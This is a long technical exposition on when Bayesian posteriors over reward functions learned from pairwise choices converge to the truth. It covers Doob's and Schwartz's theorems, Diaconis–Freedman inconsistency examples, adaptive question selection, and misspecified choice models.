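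The logistic and normal rules are hard to tell apart. Suppose a person chooses A over B with probability 0.731, and B over C with the same probability. Under the logistic rule, each step is 1 unit, so the probability of choosing A over C is σ(2) = 0.881. Under the normal rule, each step is 0.616 units, and the probability is Φ(1.232) = 0.891, one percentage point higher.

After n comparisons of A with C, the observed share of choices has a standard error of about 0.32/√n. A gap of 0.010 equals two standard errors when n is about 4,000, assuming the analyst already knows the other two probabilities exactly. An analyst who had to estimate all three would need roughly 8,000 comparisons of each pair. Even then, the observed gap would reach two standard errors only about half the time.

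Comparing options that are further apart makes it easier to tell the logistic rule from the normal rule. In a chain of five options with a choice probability of 0.731 at each step, the logistic rule predicts that the person will choose the first over the last 98.2% of the time, and the normal rule predicts 99.3%. About 570 comparisons of those two options would separate the rules by two standard errors, if the analyst knew the other probabilities. But because the test depends on rare mistakes, a few careless clicks by someone who follows the normal rule could make the logistic rule look correct.

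The choice between the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models seldom matters for ranking. Jayasinghe and colleagues note that the two models' curves are nearly identical after rescaling, and they tested their Bradley–Terry method mostly on data generated from Thurstone's model.

The rule matters more for the size of preferences. If a person chooses A over B 99% of the time and B over C 73.1% of the time, A's lead over B is 4.6 times B's lead over C under the logistic rule, but 3.8 times under the normal rule. Suppose an assistant can either deliver B for certain or take a gamble that gives A if it succeeds and C if it fails. If rewards measure how the person values gambles, the assistant should gamble when the chance of success exceeds 18% under the logistic rule and 21% under the normal rule. More comparisons of the same two pairs would not settle which threshold is right.

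### Doob's theorem

In 1949 Joseph Doob proved a general result about when a posterior converges to the truth. Suppose the true reward function is drawn from the analyst's prior, the observations are independent draws from the same distribution, and the model is identifiable. Then, with probability one, the posterior concentrates in every neighbourhood of the true reward function as observations accumulate. For pairwise feedback, each observation is a randomly drawn pair together with the person's choice.

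In outline, the proof tracks the posterior probability of any set of reward functions from one answer to the next. Before each answer, the expected new probability equals the current one, so the sequence is a martingale. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges to a limit. By the law of large numbers, an endless record of choices also reveals the choice probabilities, and identifiability means that only one reward function matches them. The limit is therefore 1 if the set contains the true reward function and 0 if it does not. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) fills in the technical details, the hardest of which is to show that the map from endless data to the truth is measurable, so that its output has a probability distribution.

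For a person whose reward function is fixed, the theorem guarantees that the posterior is consistent unless the true reward function lies in an exception set, which has prior probability zero. Critics have pointed out that this guarantees very little if the prior is bad. If an analyst puts all the prior probability on one candidate, the theorem still holds, but the posterior is wrong for anyone with a different reward function. The three-candidate prior from the first section has the same weakness. It allowed only reward differences of −1, 0 and 1, so its exception set includes every other number.

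Miller replies to this criticism that the theorem is valuable when the prior is well chosen. If the reward function has finitely many parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, a set with zero prior probability, such as the exception set, also has zero volume, so almost every possible person is outside it.

He also accepts the criticism that we can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular reward function is an exception. For example, the set of reward functions that give A and B equal rewards has zero volume, so Doob's theorem alone does not guarantee convergence for someone who is indifferent between A and B. When there are infinitely many parameters, the set of exceptions can also be very large, even if the prior looks sensible.

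### A consistency proof, step by step

For a Bradley–Terry model with finitely many parameters, a direct proof can remove the exceptions. Shen and colleagues give such a proof for their weighted-sum model in Proposition 2. Their proof also covers people who do not follow the model, but the steps are easier to see when people do follow it.

For each comparison, let c be the list of differences between the two outputs' scores on each criterion. Let β be the user's weights divided by the temperature. The user chooses the first output with probability σ(β·c), where β·c is the sum of the differences, each multiplied by the matching entry of β. The task is to show that the posterior concentrates on the true value, β*.

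Each candidate β assigns a probability to every observed choice. Let the loss Rₙ(β) be the average negative logarithm of these probabilities over n comparisons, so that the likelihood equals exp(−nRₙ(β)), and let R(β) be its limit as n grows. R(β) equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the candidate's, plus a constant that is the same for all candidates. The divergence is never negative and is zero at β*, so no candidate has a lower R than β*.

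The proof must also show that no other candidate does equally well. For a single pair, the curvature of the loss is p(1 − p), where p is the candidate's choice probability, and this is positive for any finite reward difference. With several criteria, each comparison curves the loss only in the direction of its own vector c, so Shen and colleagues require the questions to vary in every direction, meaning that the average of the matrix ccᵀ must be positive definite. R is then strictly convex, and its only minimum is at β*. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, where each option has its own reward, the corresponding condition is that regularly compared pairs form a connected graph.

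By the law of large numbers, the average loss Rₙ(β) approaches the expected loss R(β) for any single candidate β as the number of comparisons n grows. The slope of the loss is bounded, so neighbouring candidates have similar losses. This makes the convergence uniform over any bounded region of candidates, meaning that the largest gap between Rₙ and R in the region also shrinks to zero.

**Candidates far from the truth.** On a sphere of radius ε around β*, R is higher than at β* by at least some positive amount η, because the bowl has only one lowest point. After enough comparisons, Rₙ is within η/8 of R throughout the ball, so Rₙ is at least 3η/4 higher everywhere on the sphere than at β*. Beyond the sphere, Rₙ is at least as high, because a convex function that has risen between the centre and the sphere keeps rising further out. Without this step, we could not rule out a distant candidate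 that fits well, since nothing limits how large the entries of β can be.

**Full support.** Close enough to β*, every candidate's Rₙ is less than 3η/8 above that of β*. A prior with full support gives this small neighbourhood some positive probability, which we can call q. The candidates outside the sphere together contribute at most exp(−n(Rₙ(β*) + 3η/4)) to the sum in Bayes' rule. The small neighbourhood contributes at least q × exp(−n(Rₙ(β*) + 3η/8)). Dividing one by the other gives

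posterior probability outside the sphere ≤ exp(−3nη/8) / q.

The right-hand side shrinks exponentially as n grows, for any ε and any positive q. If the prior gives the neighbourhood a tenth as much probability, the bound is ten times larger, but a fixed number of extra comparisons makes up for it. If q is zero, the bound is uninformative.

Full support is a fairly mild requirement for these weights. A Dirichlet prior gives zero probability to a user putting exactly no weight on humour, but it gives positive probability to every range of small weights, so the posterior still converges to the true weights for this user. It does not for a user who dislikes humour, because the prior rules out negative weights. The proposition also leaves out users who choose entirely at random. Their β is zero, and any set of weights fits their choices equally well if the temperature is high enough.

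The proof establishes a limiting result, but its constants are too loose to be useful for planning a study. For a single pair with a true reward difference of 1 and a sphere of radius 0.5, η is about 0.023. The proof requires Rₙ to stay within η/8 of R, which happens with 95% probability only after about 200,000 comparisons. Yet after just 80 comparisons, a 95% credible interval typically extends only about 0.5 either side of its centre.

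The proof also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Shen and colleagues note that their own experiments do not fully meet this assumption, because they drew comparisons from a finite pool in which several pairs could share a prompt or output. The same problem arises whenever a dataset contains several comparisons of one chatbot answer and the model does not give that answer its own reward. If the model scores the answer wrongly, all those comparisons share the error, so they carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons.

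### How quickly the posterior narrows

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the posterior after many comparisons. If the model is correct and has finitely many parameters, and the prior density is continuous and positive around the truth, the posterior approaches a Gaussian distribution that does not depend on the prior. This distribution is centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and its variance is the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby parameter values.

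For one pair, each comparison adds p(1 − p) to the information about the reward difference, where p is the choice probability. When p is 0.73, this is about 0.197, so 100 comparisons give 19.7. The standard deviation of the reward difference is then 1/√19.7, or about 0.23. If the estimate is 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 1.44, which corresponds to choice probabilities from 64% to 81%. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many comparisons.

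The same calculation shows how the prior's influence shrinks as comparisons accumulate. If the two rewards have independent Gaussian priors with a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a prior variance of 2, so the prior contributes 1/2 = 0.5 units of information. At a choice probability of 0.73, that is about a third of the total information after 5 comparisons and 2.5% after 100.

When a person almost always chooses the same option from a pair, each comparison gives less information about the size of the difference. At a choice probability of 0.99, 100 comparisons leave a standard deviation of about 1, because the estimate depends on roughly one mistake. The Gaussian approximation is also poor there, since the person may well make none. An analyst who only needs to know which option is better can stop much earlier.

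A connected graph guarantees convergence, and how fast the posterior converges depends on the graph's shape. If A and K are linked only by a chain of ten pairs, each with 100 comparisons and a choice probability of 0.73, the standard deviation of the difference between A and K is about 0.71. If a single pair joins two large groups of options, the estimated gap between the groups is only as precise as the estimate for that pair, however many comparisons are made within each group.

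Under the conditions of the theorem, credible intervals eventually have the right coverage, since the posterior has the same centre and width as the sampling distribution of the maximum-likelihood estimate. If a user gives some criterion exactly zero weight, the posterior still converges, but the weight can't go below zero, so the posterior piles up against that limit instead of forming a symmetric bell around it. Its ordinary 95% interval, which leaves out 2.5% of the probability on each side, will never contain the true value.

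The theorem also assumes a fixed number of options, whereas a leaderboard keeps adding models. Results for growing sets of options mostly concern maximum likelihood. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recounts Simons and Yao's 1999 proof that maximum likelihood estimates are consistent and approximately Gaussian when the number of options grows and every pair receives the same number of comparisons. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) extends the Gaussian approximation to much sparser data, under both the logistic and the normal rule. Neither result automatically carries over to the posterior, because the number of parameters the prior affects also grows.

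### When earlier answers determine later questions

The proof of Proposition 2 assumes that questions are chosen at random, but many systems choose each question based on earlier answers. The posterior is still calculated the same way if the system picks each pair using only the record so far, because the probability of picking that pair is then the same under every candidate reward function and cancels in Bayes' rule. It would not cancel if users chose the pairs based on preferences that the record did not yet show.

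The posterior can fail to converge to the true preferences if the system stops asking about some options. Suppose C is better than A by one unit of reward, and an app drops any option that loses its first comparison. If that comparison is between A and C, the user will pick A by mistake 27% of the time. The app will then drop C and never learn that it was better, no matter how many questions it asks about the remaining options.

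Jayasinghe and colleagues prove consistency for adaptively chosen pairs, provided every pair keeps a positive share of the comparisons in the long run. Adaptive choice makes the answers dependent, but the difference between each answer and its expected value given the record so far still averages zero, so they can use the martingale version of the law of large numbers instead of the ordinary one. They also obtain the Bernstein–von Mises approximation if the average information per comparison converges to a fixed limit. To keep every pair's share positive, they suggest choosing a pair at random with probability ε and the most informative pair otherwise.

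Their simulations suggest that the condition is stricter than necessary. With 15 essays and 450 comparisons, a rule that always selected the most uncertain pair covered only 49% of the 105 possible pairs. Another rule, designed to separate the estimated qualities, covered 66%. Both still ranked the essays about as well as versions with random exploration, or slightly better. This is not very surprising, because 14 well-chosen pairs are enough to connect 15 essays.

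A run of 450 comparisons also cannot show whether a rule meets a condition about the long run. Jayasinghe and colleagues treat two other rules as meeting it because they covered 99% of pairs, but either rule could later stop selecting some of them. Random exploration does guarantee that the condition is met, but it covers the pairs slowly. Even with ε at 0.2, the random questions would include any particular pair less than once, on average, in 450 comparisons.

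Jayasinghe and colleagues also show that the posterior probability of the correct ranking approaches one if no two options are exactly equal. If two options are equal, the posterior probability that A is better does not converge. The Bernstein–von Mises approximation implies that, after many comparisons, this probability is about equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In about 10% of studies comparing two equal options, the analyst would therefore be at least 95% sure that one was better. The estimated difference would still shrink towards zero, so it is safer to report its size along with the probability.

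The set of questions also determines whether the posterior can converge on the true preferences. Birge, Li and Sun (2022), in *Learning from Stochastically Revealed Preference*, study shoppers who buy the affordable bundle they like best. Each shopper's tastes vary randomly around a common average, and the analyst wants to learn that average and the amount of variation. The posterior concentrates on parameter values that predict almost the same purchases as the true values, within a margin that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of purchases. It converges on the true values only if all other values would lead to different purchases at the prices offered.

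Accurate prediction requires weaker conditions than recovering the true preferences. Birge and colleagues show that the posterior's predictions for new shopping trips become accurate even if several parameter values remain possible, provided that the new prices come from the same finite set as the old ones. A shop could therefore predict sales well at its usual prices without knowing how its customers would respond to a new discount.

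Birge and colleagues add that their results still hold when the analyst chooses the prices, if we treat the chosen prices as given. This argument is sound for prices fixed in advance. If later prices depend on earlier purchases, the list of prices carries information about those purchases, and a martingale proof like Jayasinghe and colleagues' is safer. Birge and colleagues leave open how much a well-designed set of questions could speed up learning.

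Some methods explore without a separate random step. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that learns to act by showing a person two attempts at a task. For each attempt, the program draws a reward function from its posterior, along with a model of how the environment responds to actions, and follows the best policy for that draw. The person says which attempt was better, and the program updates the posterior.

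The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the program tried some action in some situation only finitely many times. The posterior for that action's reward would stay wide, so a later draw would eventually make the reward high enough for the program to try the action again. Novoseller and colleagues conclude that the sampled rewards converge on the true ones with probability 1 − δ, where the designer sets the failure probability δ. The sampled policies then converge on the best policy. The program's total shortfall over T steps, compared with always acting optimally, eventually grows only in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per step goes to zero.

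The two attempts in a comparison always have the same number of steps, so adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison. The comparisons therefore can't determine that constant, and the posterior can converge at most on the differences between rewards. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, because the constant adds the same amount to every policy's total reward.

The theorem also assumes a linear choice rule, in which the probability of choosing the better attempt rises linearly with the difference in reward. The program fits the rewards by linear regression, and its posterior is a Gaussian that the designers widen to make the proof work. Novoseller and colleagues conjecture that the argument extends to other models. In simulations where people followed the logistic rule, the method performed well on three small control problems. On one of them, most versions of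 the method did best with moderately noisy answers, because nearly error-free answers made it harder for the program to abandon a mediocre policy it had found early.

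## Why can a prior that rules nothing out still lead to the wrong answer?

The consistency proof in the previous section worked because each user's reward function had a fixed, finite number of weights. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) explain in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that in smooth models of this kind, the posterior converges on the true value exactly when the prior's support includes it. Full support is also enough when each observation has finitely many possible outcomes. A person comparing ten options can produce only 90 different observations, two for each of 45 pairs, so the analyst could learn all 45 choice probabilities even without the Bradley–Terry model.

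The number of possible chatbot answers is unlimited. If a reward function can take any shape over them, describing it takes infinitely many numbers. A prior can then give some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth and still produce a posterior that converges on something else.

### Nearness and fit

A prior with full support gives positive probability to some candidates near the truth. But the posterior gives more weight to candidates that fit the observed choices, and a candidate can be near the truth on average and still fit those choices badly.

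Suppose a person chooses the better option 73% of the time in 99% of pairs, and is indifferent in the remaining 1%. Candidate X has the right choice probabilities for the 99%, but assigns a reward difference of 40 to the other pairs. Candidate Y treats the person as indifferent about everything. The average squared error in the choice probabilities is 0.0025 for X and 0.053 for Y, so X is much closer to the truth by this measure.

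However, X assigns almost zero probability to some choices the person actually makes. Each time the person picks an option that X rates 40 units lower, X's likelihood shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁷. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is 0.19 per comparison for X and 0.11 for Y, so after 10,000 comparisons Y will almost certainly have the higher likelihood. A prior can have full support even if all its candidates near the truth resemble X, with closer candidates misjudging fewer pairs but making larger errors on them.

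Freedman published an example of this failure in 1963. The observations are positive whole numbers drawn from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. Freedman's prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, but the posterior converges on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. Each neighbourhood restricts the probabilities of only finitely many numbers, so a distribution in it could match the true one on the first million numbers and still badly mispredict larger ones.

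Freedman also found a prior with full support whose posterior is consistent only for a topologically negligible set of true distributions. Coram (2002) points out in *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* that this prior gives no probability to some of the neighbourhoods defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It therefore lacks Kullback–Leibler support.

### Priors that analysts might really use

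Bayesians objected that nobody would use Freedman's priors, which he had designed to fail. In *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location* (1986), Diaconis and Freedman responded with priors that practising Bayesians had suggested. In their example, an analyst estimates the centre of a set of measurements whose errors have an unknown symmetric distribution. The analyst gives the centre a normal prior and the error distribution a Dirichlet process prior, a standard prior over whole distributions. The Dirichlet process needs an initial guess at the error distribution, here a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails.

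Suppose the true centre is 0 and nearly all the errors are close to −2 or 2. With many measurements, the posterior mean is close to 1.73 about half the time and close to −1.73 the other half. The ordinary average of the measurements converges to 0.

The prior leads to the wrong answer because every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process puts all its probability on separate points. It therefore predicts exact repeats, but precise measurements of a continuous quantity don't repeat. In this example, the calculation ends up treating the errors as if they followed the Cauchy distribution, so the best centre θ minimises the average of log(1 + (x − θ)²) over the measurements x. For measurements at −2 and 2, that gives θ = ±√3, or about ±1.73. A centre near one cluster fits that cluster well, and because the Cauchy distribution has heavy tails, the distance to the other cluster adds only a small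 penalty.

Diaconis and Freedman also show that the posterior is consistent if the error density has a single peak. In the discussion printed with their paper, Andrew Barron blamed the Dirichlet prior for the inconsistency, because it gives the data an exponentially smaller likelihood than simpler models do.

*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) describes an easier way to get the wrong answer with the same prior. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the distribution of times people take to answer a question, and starts with a guess. A Dirichlet process prior gives this guess the weight of α observations. After N measurements, the estimate is a weighted average of the guess and the observed distribution, with weights proportional to α and N. If α is fixed, the influence of the guess disappears as N grows.

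But an analyst who doesn't know how much to trust the guess may give α a prior as well. If α is 1, the model predicts a 50% chance that the second measurement exactly equals the first. The measurements never repeat, so each new one is evidence for a larger α, which gives the guess more weight. Only the prior on α holds this back, so the result depends on how quickly that prior falls for large values. Linero's formulas give these results when each prior on α has a scale of 1:

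| Prior on α | Most probable α after 1,000 measurements | Share of the guess in the final estimate, as measurements accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | about 30 | 0% |
| Exponential | about 470 | 32% |
| Half-Cauchy | about 250,000 | 100% |

Suppose the guess is that half of people take longer than five seconds, and the true figure is 20%. With the exponential prior, the estimate converges on about 30%. With the half-Cauchy prior, it converges on 50%, the same as the original guess. Yet all three priors have full support if the guess does.

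Linero saw a version of this problem when reviewing someone else's work, so he doesn't consider it contrived. That analyst was estimating many distributions at once and wanted to express ignorance about how strongly to pull them towards a common guess. Learning this strength from the data is standard and useful in other hierarchical models. Linero suggests choosing α by its prediction error on held-out data instead of giving it a prior. A Dirichlet process mixture, which smooths the separate points into a continuous distribution, would also avoid the inconsistency. But he considers the plain Dirichlet process more practical when the analyst doesn't need smooth densities, because mixtures have many more settings and are hard to fit reliably.

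The problem seems fairly general. In *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, Freedman and Diaconis (1983) showed that mixing a single extra candidate into a prior whose posterior is consistent can make the posterior inconsistent.

Pairwise choices avoid the problem with repeated values because each answer is either A or B. Amewou-Atisso, Ghosal and colleagues put a Dirichlet process prior on the unknown distribution that turns a score into a yes-or-no answer, and discuss the consistency of the posterior. The probability of a yes depends only on how much of that distribution lies below the score, which a distribution made of many separate points can approximate well.

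### A person with no preferences

Inference from choice data can also fail in a way that Diaconis and Freedman found in a model of yes-or-no answers. Each question has an infinite list of yes-or-no features. At depth *k*, the probability of a yes depends only on the first *k* features, which have 2ᵏ possible combinations. Each combination has its own probability of a yes, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The prior over depths gives positive weight to every *k*.

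*Nonparametric Binary Regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1993) shows that the posterior is consistent for every true function if the prior's weights fall quickly enough as the depth increases. If they fall too slowly, the posterior is inconsistent when every answer is a fair coin flip. Diaconis and Freedman later explained why in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*.

Suppose the analyst asks N = 2ⁿ questions, one for each combination of the first n features. In any model of depth n or more, every question has its own probability of a yes, and the analyst sees only one answer to it. That probability averages 1/2 under the uniform prior. Each of these models therefore gives any record of N answers a probability of 1/2ᴺ, the same as a fair coin would.

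In the depth-0 model, every question has the same probability of a yes. The model's prior includes the true value, 1/2, but also covers every other value, so an evenly split record has a probability of only about √(π/(2N)) × 1/2ᴺ. The same record is about 26 times as likely under a deep model when N is 1,024, and about 820 times as likely when N is about a million.

Whether this advantage matters depends on the weights. The table below shows the posterior probability of the deep models when the answers split evenly.

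| Prior weight on depth *k* | After 1,024 answers | After 1,048,576 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/2ᵏ | 5% | 0.2% |
| Proportional to 1/(*k* + 1)² | 70% | 98% |

For consistency, the total prior weight of the deep models has to fall faster than roughly 1/√N.

Diaconis and Freedman do not discuss preferences, but we can treat each question as a pair of options and each answer as a choice. A person who is indifferent between all options then answers like a fair coin. If the prior's weights fall slowly, the posterior puts more and more probability on this person having preferences that follow no simple pattern, many of them strong. In a function drawn from the posterior, about half of all pairs have a choice probability below 25% or above 75%.

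On this interpretation, the damage depends on how a system uses the posterior. The predicted probability of choosing either option, averaged over all candidates, stays close to 50% for most new pairs, which is correct. But a system that acts on a single draw from the posterior, as in Novoseller and colleagues' method, might pay extra for an option that the person doesn't care about.

The interpretation also leaves out the structure of the Bradley–Terry model. If no option appears in more than one comparison, and the rewards have independent and identical priors, the average choice probability is again 1/2 and much the same problem arises. Choices provide more evidence when options recur. An indifferent person who compares A with B, B with C and C with A will produce a cycle 25% of the time, and strong preferences based on rewards would make cycles rarer.

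Coram and Lalley (2006), in *Consistency of Bayes Estimators of a Binary Regression Function*, found the same exception with a more flexible prior. They describe each question by a number between 0 and 1, and their candidates are step functions with any number of jumps at any locations. The posterior is consistent for every true function except the constant 1/2, however slowly the prior weights fall as the number of jumps grows. They note that 1/2 is special because it is the prior mean. For preferences, this exception is hard to move elsewhere, because Whelan's rule that swapping two options' labels should make no difference forces the prior mean to be 1/2 for every pair.

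Asking each question twice may help. Diaconis and Freedman suggest that the problem arises because a single flip, averaged over coins of unknown bias, is equivalent to another coin flip. This is not true of two flips of the same coin. An indifferent person gives the same answer both times in 50% of cases, whereas a model with a uniform prior on each choice probability predicts 67%. If an indifferent person answered 100 questions twice each, the evidence would typically favour indifference over a deep model by about 360 to 1. This assumes that people answer afresh the second time instead of remembering what they said.

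### Schwartz's theorem

In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz gave two conditions that together guarantee consistency for independent observations:

- The prior has Kullback–Leibler support at the truth.
- For every neighbourhood of the truth, there is a statistical test that distinguishes the truth from all candidates outside the neighbourhood, with error probabilities that shrink exponentially as observations accumulate.

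Her proof compares two contributions to the sum in Bayes' rule, both measured relative to the likelihood of the truth. Let *q* be the prior probability of the candidates within a divergence of ε from the truth. They fit almost as well as the truth, so they eventually contribute at least about *q* × exp(−2*n*ε) after *n* comparisons. If the test's error probability is at most exp(−*bn*), the candidates outside the neighbourhood typically contribute no more than about exp(−*bn*). Dividing the second by the first gives

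posterior probability outside the neighbourhood ≲ exp(−(*b* − 2ε)*n*) / *q*.

Under Kullback–Leibler support, *q* is positive for every positive ε, however small. If ε is below *b*/2, the bound shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons grows. For example, if *b* is 0.05, ε is 0.01 and *q* is one in a million, the bound reaches 1% after about 600 comparisons. The proof for finitely many weights had the same form but used the convexity of the loss instead of a test.

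Linero's example fails the first condition. His data come from a continuous distribution, but every candidate puts all its probability on separate points and so has infinite divergence from the truth. The 1986 example has the same defect.

The model with an indifferent person meets the first condition because the depth-0 model includes choice probabilities as close to 1/2 as we like. But it fails the second if nearness means a small average error in the choice probabilities. In a large population, each person could have strong preferences that follow no pattern. If we pick one of these people at random and ask about each pair once, every possible record is as likely as it would be from an indifferent person. No test can reliably tell this person from an indifferent one, so none can rule out all the candidates with strong preferences at once.

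Coram and Lalley explain that Kullback–Leibler support is generally enough for a weaker form of convergence, in which two candidates are close if they predict similar averages over broad groups of pairs. The analyst would learn that the indifferent person chooses the first option about half the time in any such group, but not whether preferences on individual pairs cancel out within the group.

Giving complicated functions very little prior probability is one way to make stronger tests possible. Coram and Lalley report that one standard theorem would require the probability of *m* or more jumps to fall at least as fast as *m*^(−*Cm*), for some positive constant *C*. With *C* = 1, functions with ten or more jumps could have a total prior probability of at most one in ten billion. Their result shows that this is far stricter than necessary for anyone who isn't indifferent. Such a prior may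 also favour functions that are too simple, and their preliminary analysis suggests that smooth functions are learned faster when the prior gives more weight to functions with many jumps.

Even their guarantee covers only the average error over randomly chosen questions. It doesn't ensure accuracy on the one question that matters to a user who keeps facing the same choice.

### Smooth reward functions

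Gaussian process priors can avoid both problems by assuming that similar options have similar rewards. In 2006 Subhashis Ghosal and Anindya Roy proved that, with yes-or-no answers, the posterior from such a prior converges on the true probabilities, again measured by average error. Their theorem requires the true probability of a yes to vary smoothly with the features. The prior must also produce smooth functions and allow arbitrarily short length scales, so that it can follow rapid changes.

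Schwartz's two conditions help explain why this works. Over a bounded range of features, a suitable Gaussian process gives positive probability to functions that stay within any chosen distance of a continuous reward function at every option. In the Bradley–Terry model, if a candidate's reward differences are never off by more than *d*, its average divergence from the truth is at most *d*²/8. For a maximum error of 0.1, this bound is about 0.001 per comparison. Candidate X's error of 40 on a few pairs shows why closeness has to hold everywhere and not just on average.

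Smoothness also makes tests possible. Very irregular functions have little prior probability, and the analyst can approximate the rest with a limited number of values. An indifferent person has a constant reward function, which is as smooth as possible. Strong preferences without a pattern can't easily explain that person's answers, because the candidate functions must give neighbouring pairs similar choice probabilities.

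The theorem doesn't cover reward functions that jump, as when one wrong digit makes medical advice dangerous. The posterior might still be accurate on average, because a continuous function can match such a reward function everywhere except in a narrow band around the jump. But the options in that band may matter most.

### Small changes to the model

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, examine what happens when an analyst can specify the prior only partly. Suppose the analyst wants to estimate the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1, and specifies the prior distribution of its mean, its mean square and any finite number of further moments. Many complete priors fit this description. If the measurements are precise enough, some of these priors give a posterior mean near 0 and others give one near 1, regardless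 of the number of moments or measurements.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and a larger θ makes larger measurements more likely. After one measurement of 0.5, the estimated mean is 1/2. Now we change the model so that measurements in a tiny interval around 0.5 become a billion times less likely unless θ is at least 0.999. The new model is almost identical to the old one by the usual measures of distance between distributions. But the same measurement is now strong evidence that θ is at least 0.999, and the estimated mean moves close to 1.

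An obvious objection is that nobody would choose this model without having seen the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a sensitivity analysis is meant to find the worst case for the data at hand, so its worst priors always depend on the data. They also reject excluding only priors that depend on the data "too much", because they see no way to define "too much" without circular reasoning.

Another objection is that these priors make the observed data extremely improbable. To answer it, Owhadi and colleagues limit how much the probability of the data can vary between candidates. In one example, the prior probability that a measurement exceeds 3/4 is at most 50%. If every candidate gives the data the same probability, this upper limit stays at 50% after the data arrive, but the analyst learns nothing. If the probability of the data can range from half to twice a reference value, the limit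 rises to 80%. If it can range from a tenth to ten times that value, the limit rises to 99%. They conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

The results are mathematically sound, but they don't show that a typical analysis is this fragile. In the small example, two more measurements at 0.3 and 0.7 would bring the estimate back close to 1/2, because both are very unlikely if θ is at least 0.999. The theorem holds for any number of measurements because it allows a new worst prior after each dataset, whereas an analyst normally has to keep the same one.

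Owhadi and colleagues also note that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, so this problem doesn't affect comparisons among a fixed list of options. With infinitely many options, we could build a similar example by changing each candidate's rewards only at the options the person compared. Limiting the change at every option would prevent extreme effects in small datasets. If no reward difference can change by more than 0.1, the odds between two candidates can change by a factor of at most 7.4 after ten comparisons. But this maximum factor grows exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the limit offers little protection in the worst case once there are hundreds.

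### Does a failure with prior probability zero matter?

Many Bayesians are not troubled by posterior inconsistency. The exceptions to Doob's theorem have a total prior probability of zero, so an analyst who fully believes the prior will be certain that the person's reward function is not one of them. Diaconis and Freedman accept this reasoning for a statistician who really has a sharply defined prior, and call the inconsistency "an irrelevant nuisance" in that case.

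One objection is that statisticians seldom have such a prior. An analyst may know the rough size of a reward difference, but many distributions would fit that knowledge, and the analyst usually picks one for mathematical convenience. The data soon outweigh the details of this choice in a model with few parameters, but with very many parameters, those details can determine the answer however much data there is.

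The objection is especially important for preferences, because a person's reward function isn't drawn from the analyst's prior. The prior can give indifference probability zero even if many users are indifferent. Two analysts with different priors could each be certain that their own posterior will converge, while one of them is wrong about the person they are studying.

Even if hardly anyone is exactly indifferent about everything, the posterior can be slow to converge for people who are close to that exception. Take someone who cares about nothing in the options but picks whichever comes first 51% of the time. The theorem guarantees convergence for this person, but with weights proportional to 1/(*k* + 1)², the deep models are still about as probable as the correct depth-0 model after 8,192 comparisons. By 32,768 comparisons, the correct model is ahead by about 75 to 1.

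In the LessWrong essay *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a statistician describes dismissing inconsistency results as mathematical pathologies until they considered a similar but simpler problem, estimating the share of patients who survive a treatment. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen patients survive, a sensible estimate is about 80%. But if the prior allows the chance of survival to vary sharply between similar patients, the 100 results provide almost no information about the other patients, and the estimate stays near 50%.

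The author accepts that this estimate is consistent, but it would converge extremely slowly. A prior that treats the overall survival rate as a separate unknown fixes this slowness. The author doubts that anyone could write a prior that does the same for every question a scientist might later ask. The task is smaller for an analyst of preferences, who can list in advance the averages that matter, such as how often a user prefers the shorter answer.

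Some subjective Bayesians reject the idea of a true reward function and treat probabilities purely as degrees of belief. Diaconis and Freedman give them a different reason to care about consistency. They prove that, under mild conditions, a prior is consistent for every possible truth if and only if every other Bayesian, whatever their own prior, expects their predictions to merge with those based on this prior as data accumulate. If the prior is inconsistent, another Bayesian could reasonably expect the disagreement to last forever.

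They also recommend a check they call the "what if" method. Before collecting data, the analyst invents datasets, computes the posterior for each and asks whether it is a reasonable conclusion. If it isn't, the prior doesn't express what the analyst believes and needs to change. This check covers more cases than simulating choices from the prior, because the analyst can invent people to whom the prior gives little or no probability. For the model with slowly falling weights, 1,024 simulated coin flips would be enough to reveal the problem, since the posterior would typically give most of its probability to strong preferences that the simulated person does not have.

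## What does the posterior converge to when people do not choose as the model assumes?

The consistency results so far mostly assume that people's choices follow some unknown reward function. Often the model is misspecified, meaning that no reward function in it reproduces the true choice probabilities. A prior with full support doesn't help, because it covers only the reward functions in the model. The posterior usually still converges, but to the best-fitting reward function, which can rank the options differently from most of the people who supplied the data.

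### The best-fitting reward

Suppose a share p of people choose A over B, and a candidate reward function predicts a share q. The candidate's expected loss, the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gives to people's choices, splits into two parts:

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p, q),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) and KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

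The first part, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the choices are and is the same for every candidate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting q when the true share is p. If 60% of people choose A and a candidate predicts 50%, its expected loss is 0.693, of which 0.673 is entropy and 0.020 is divergence.

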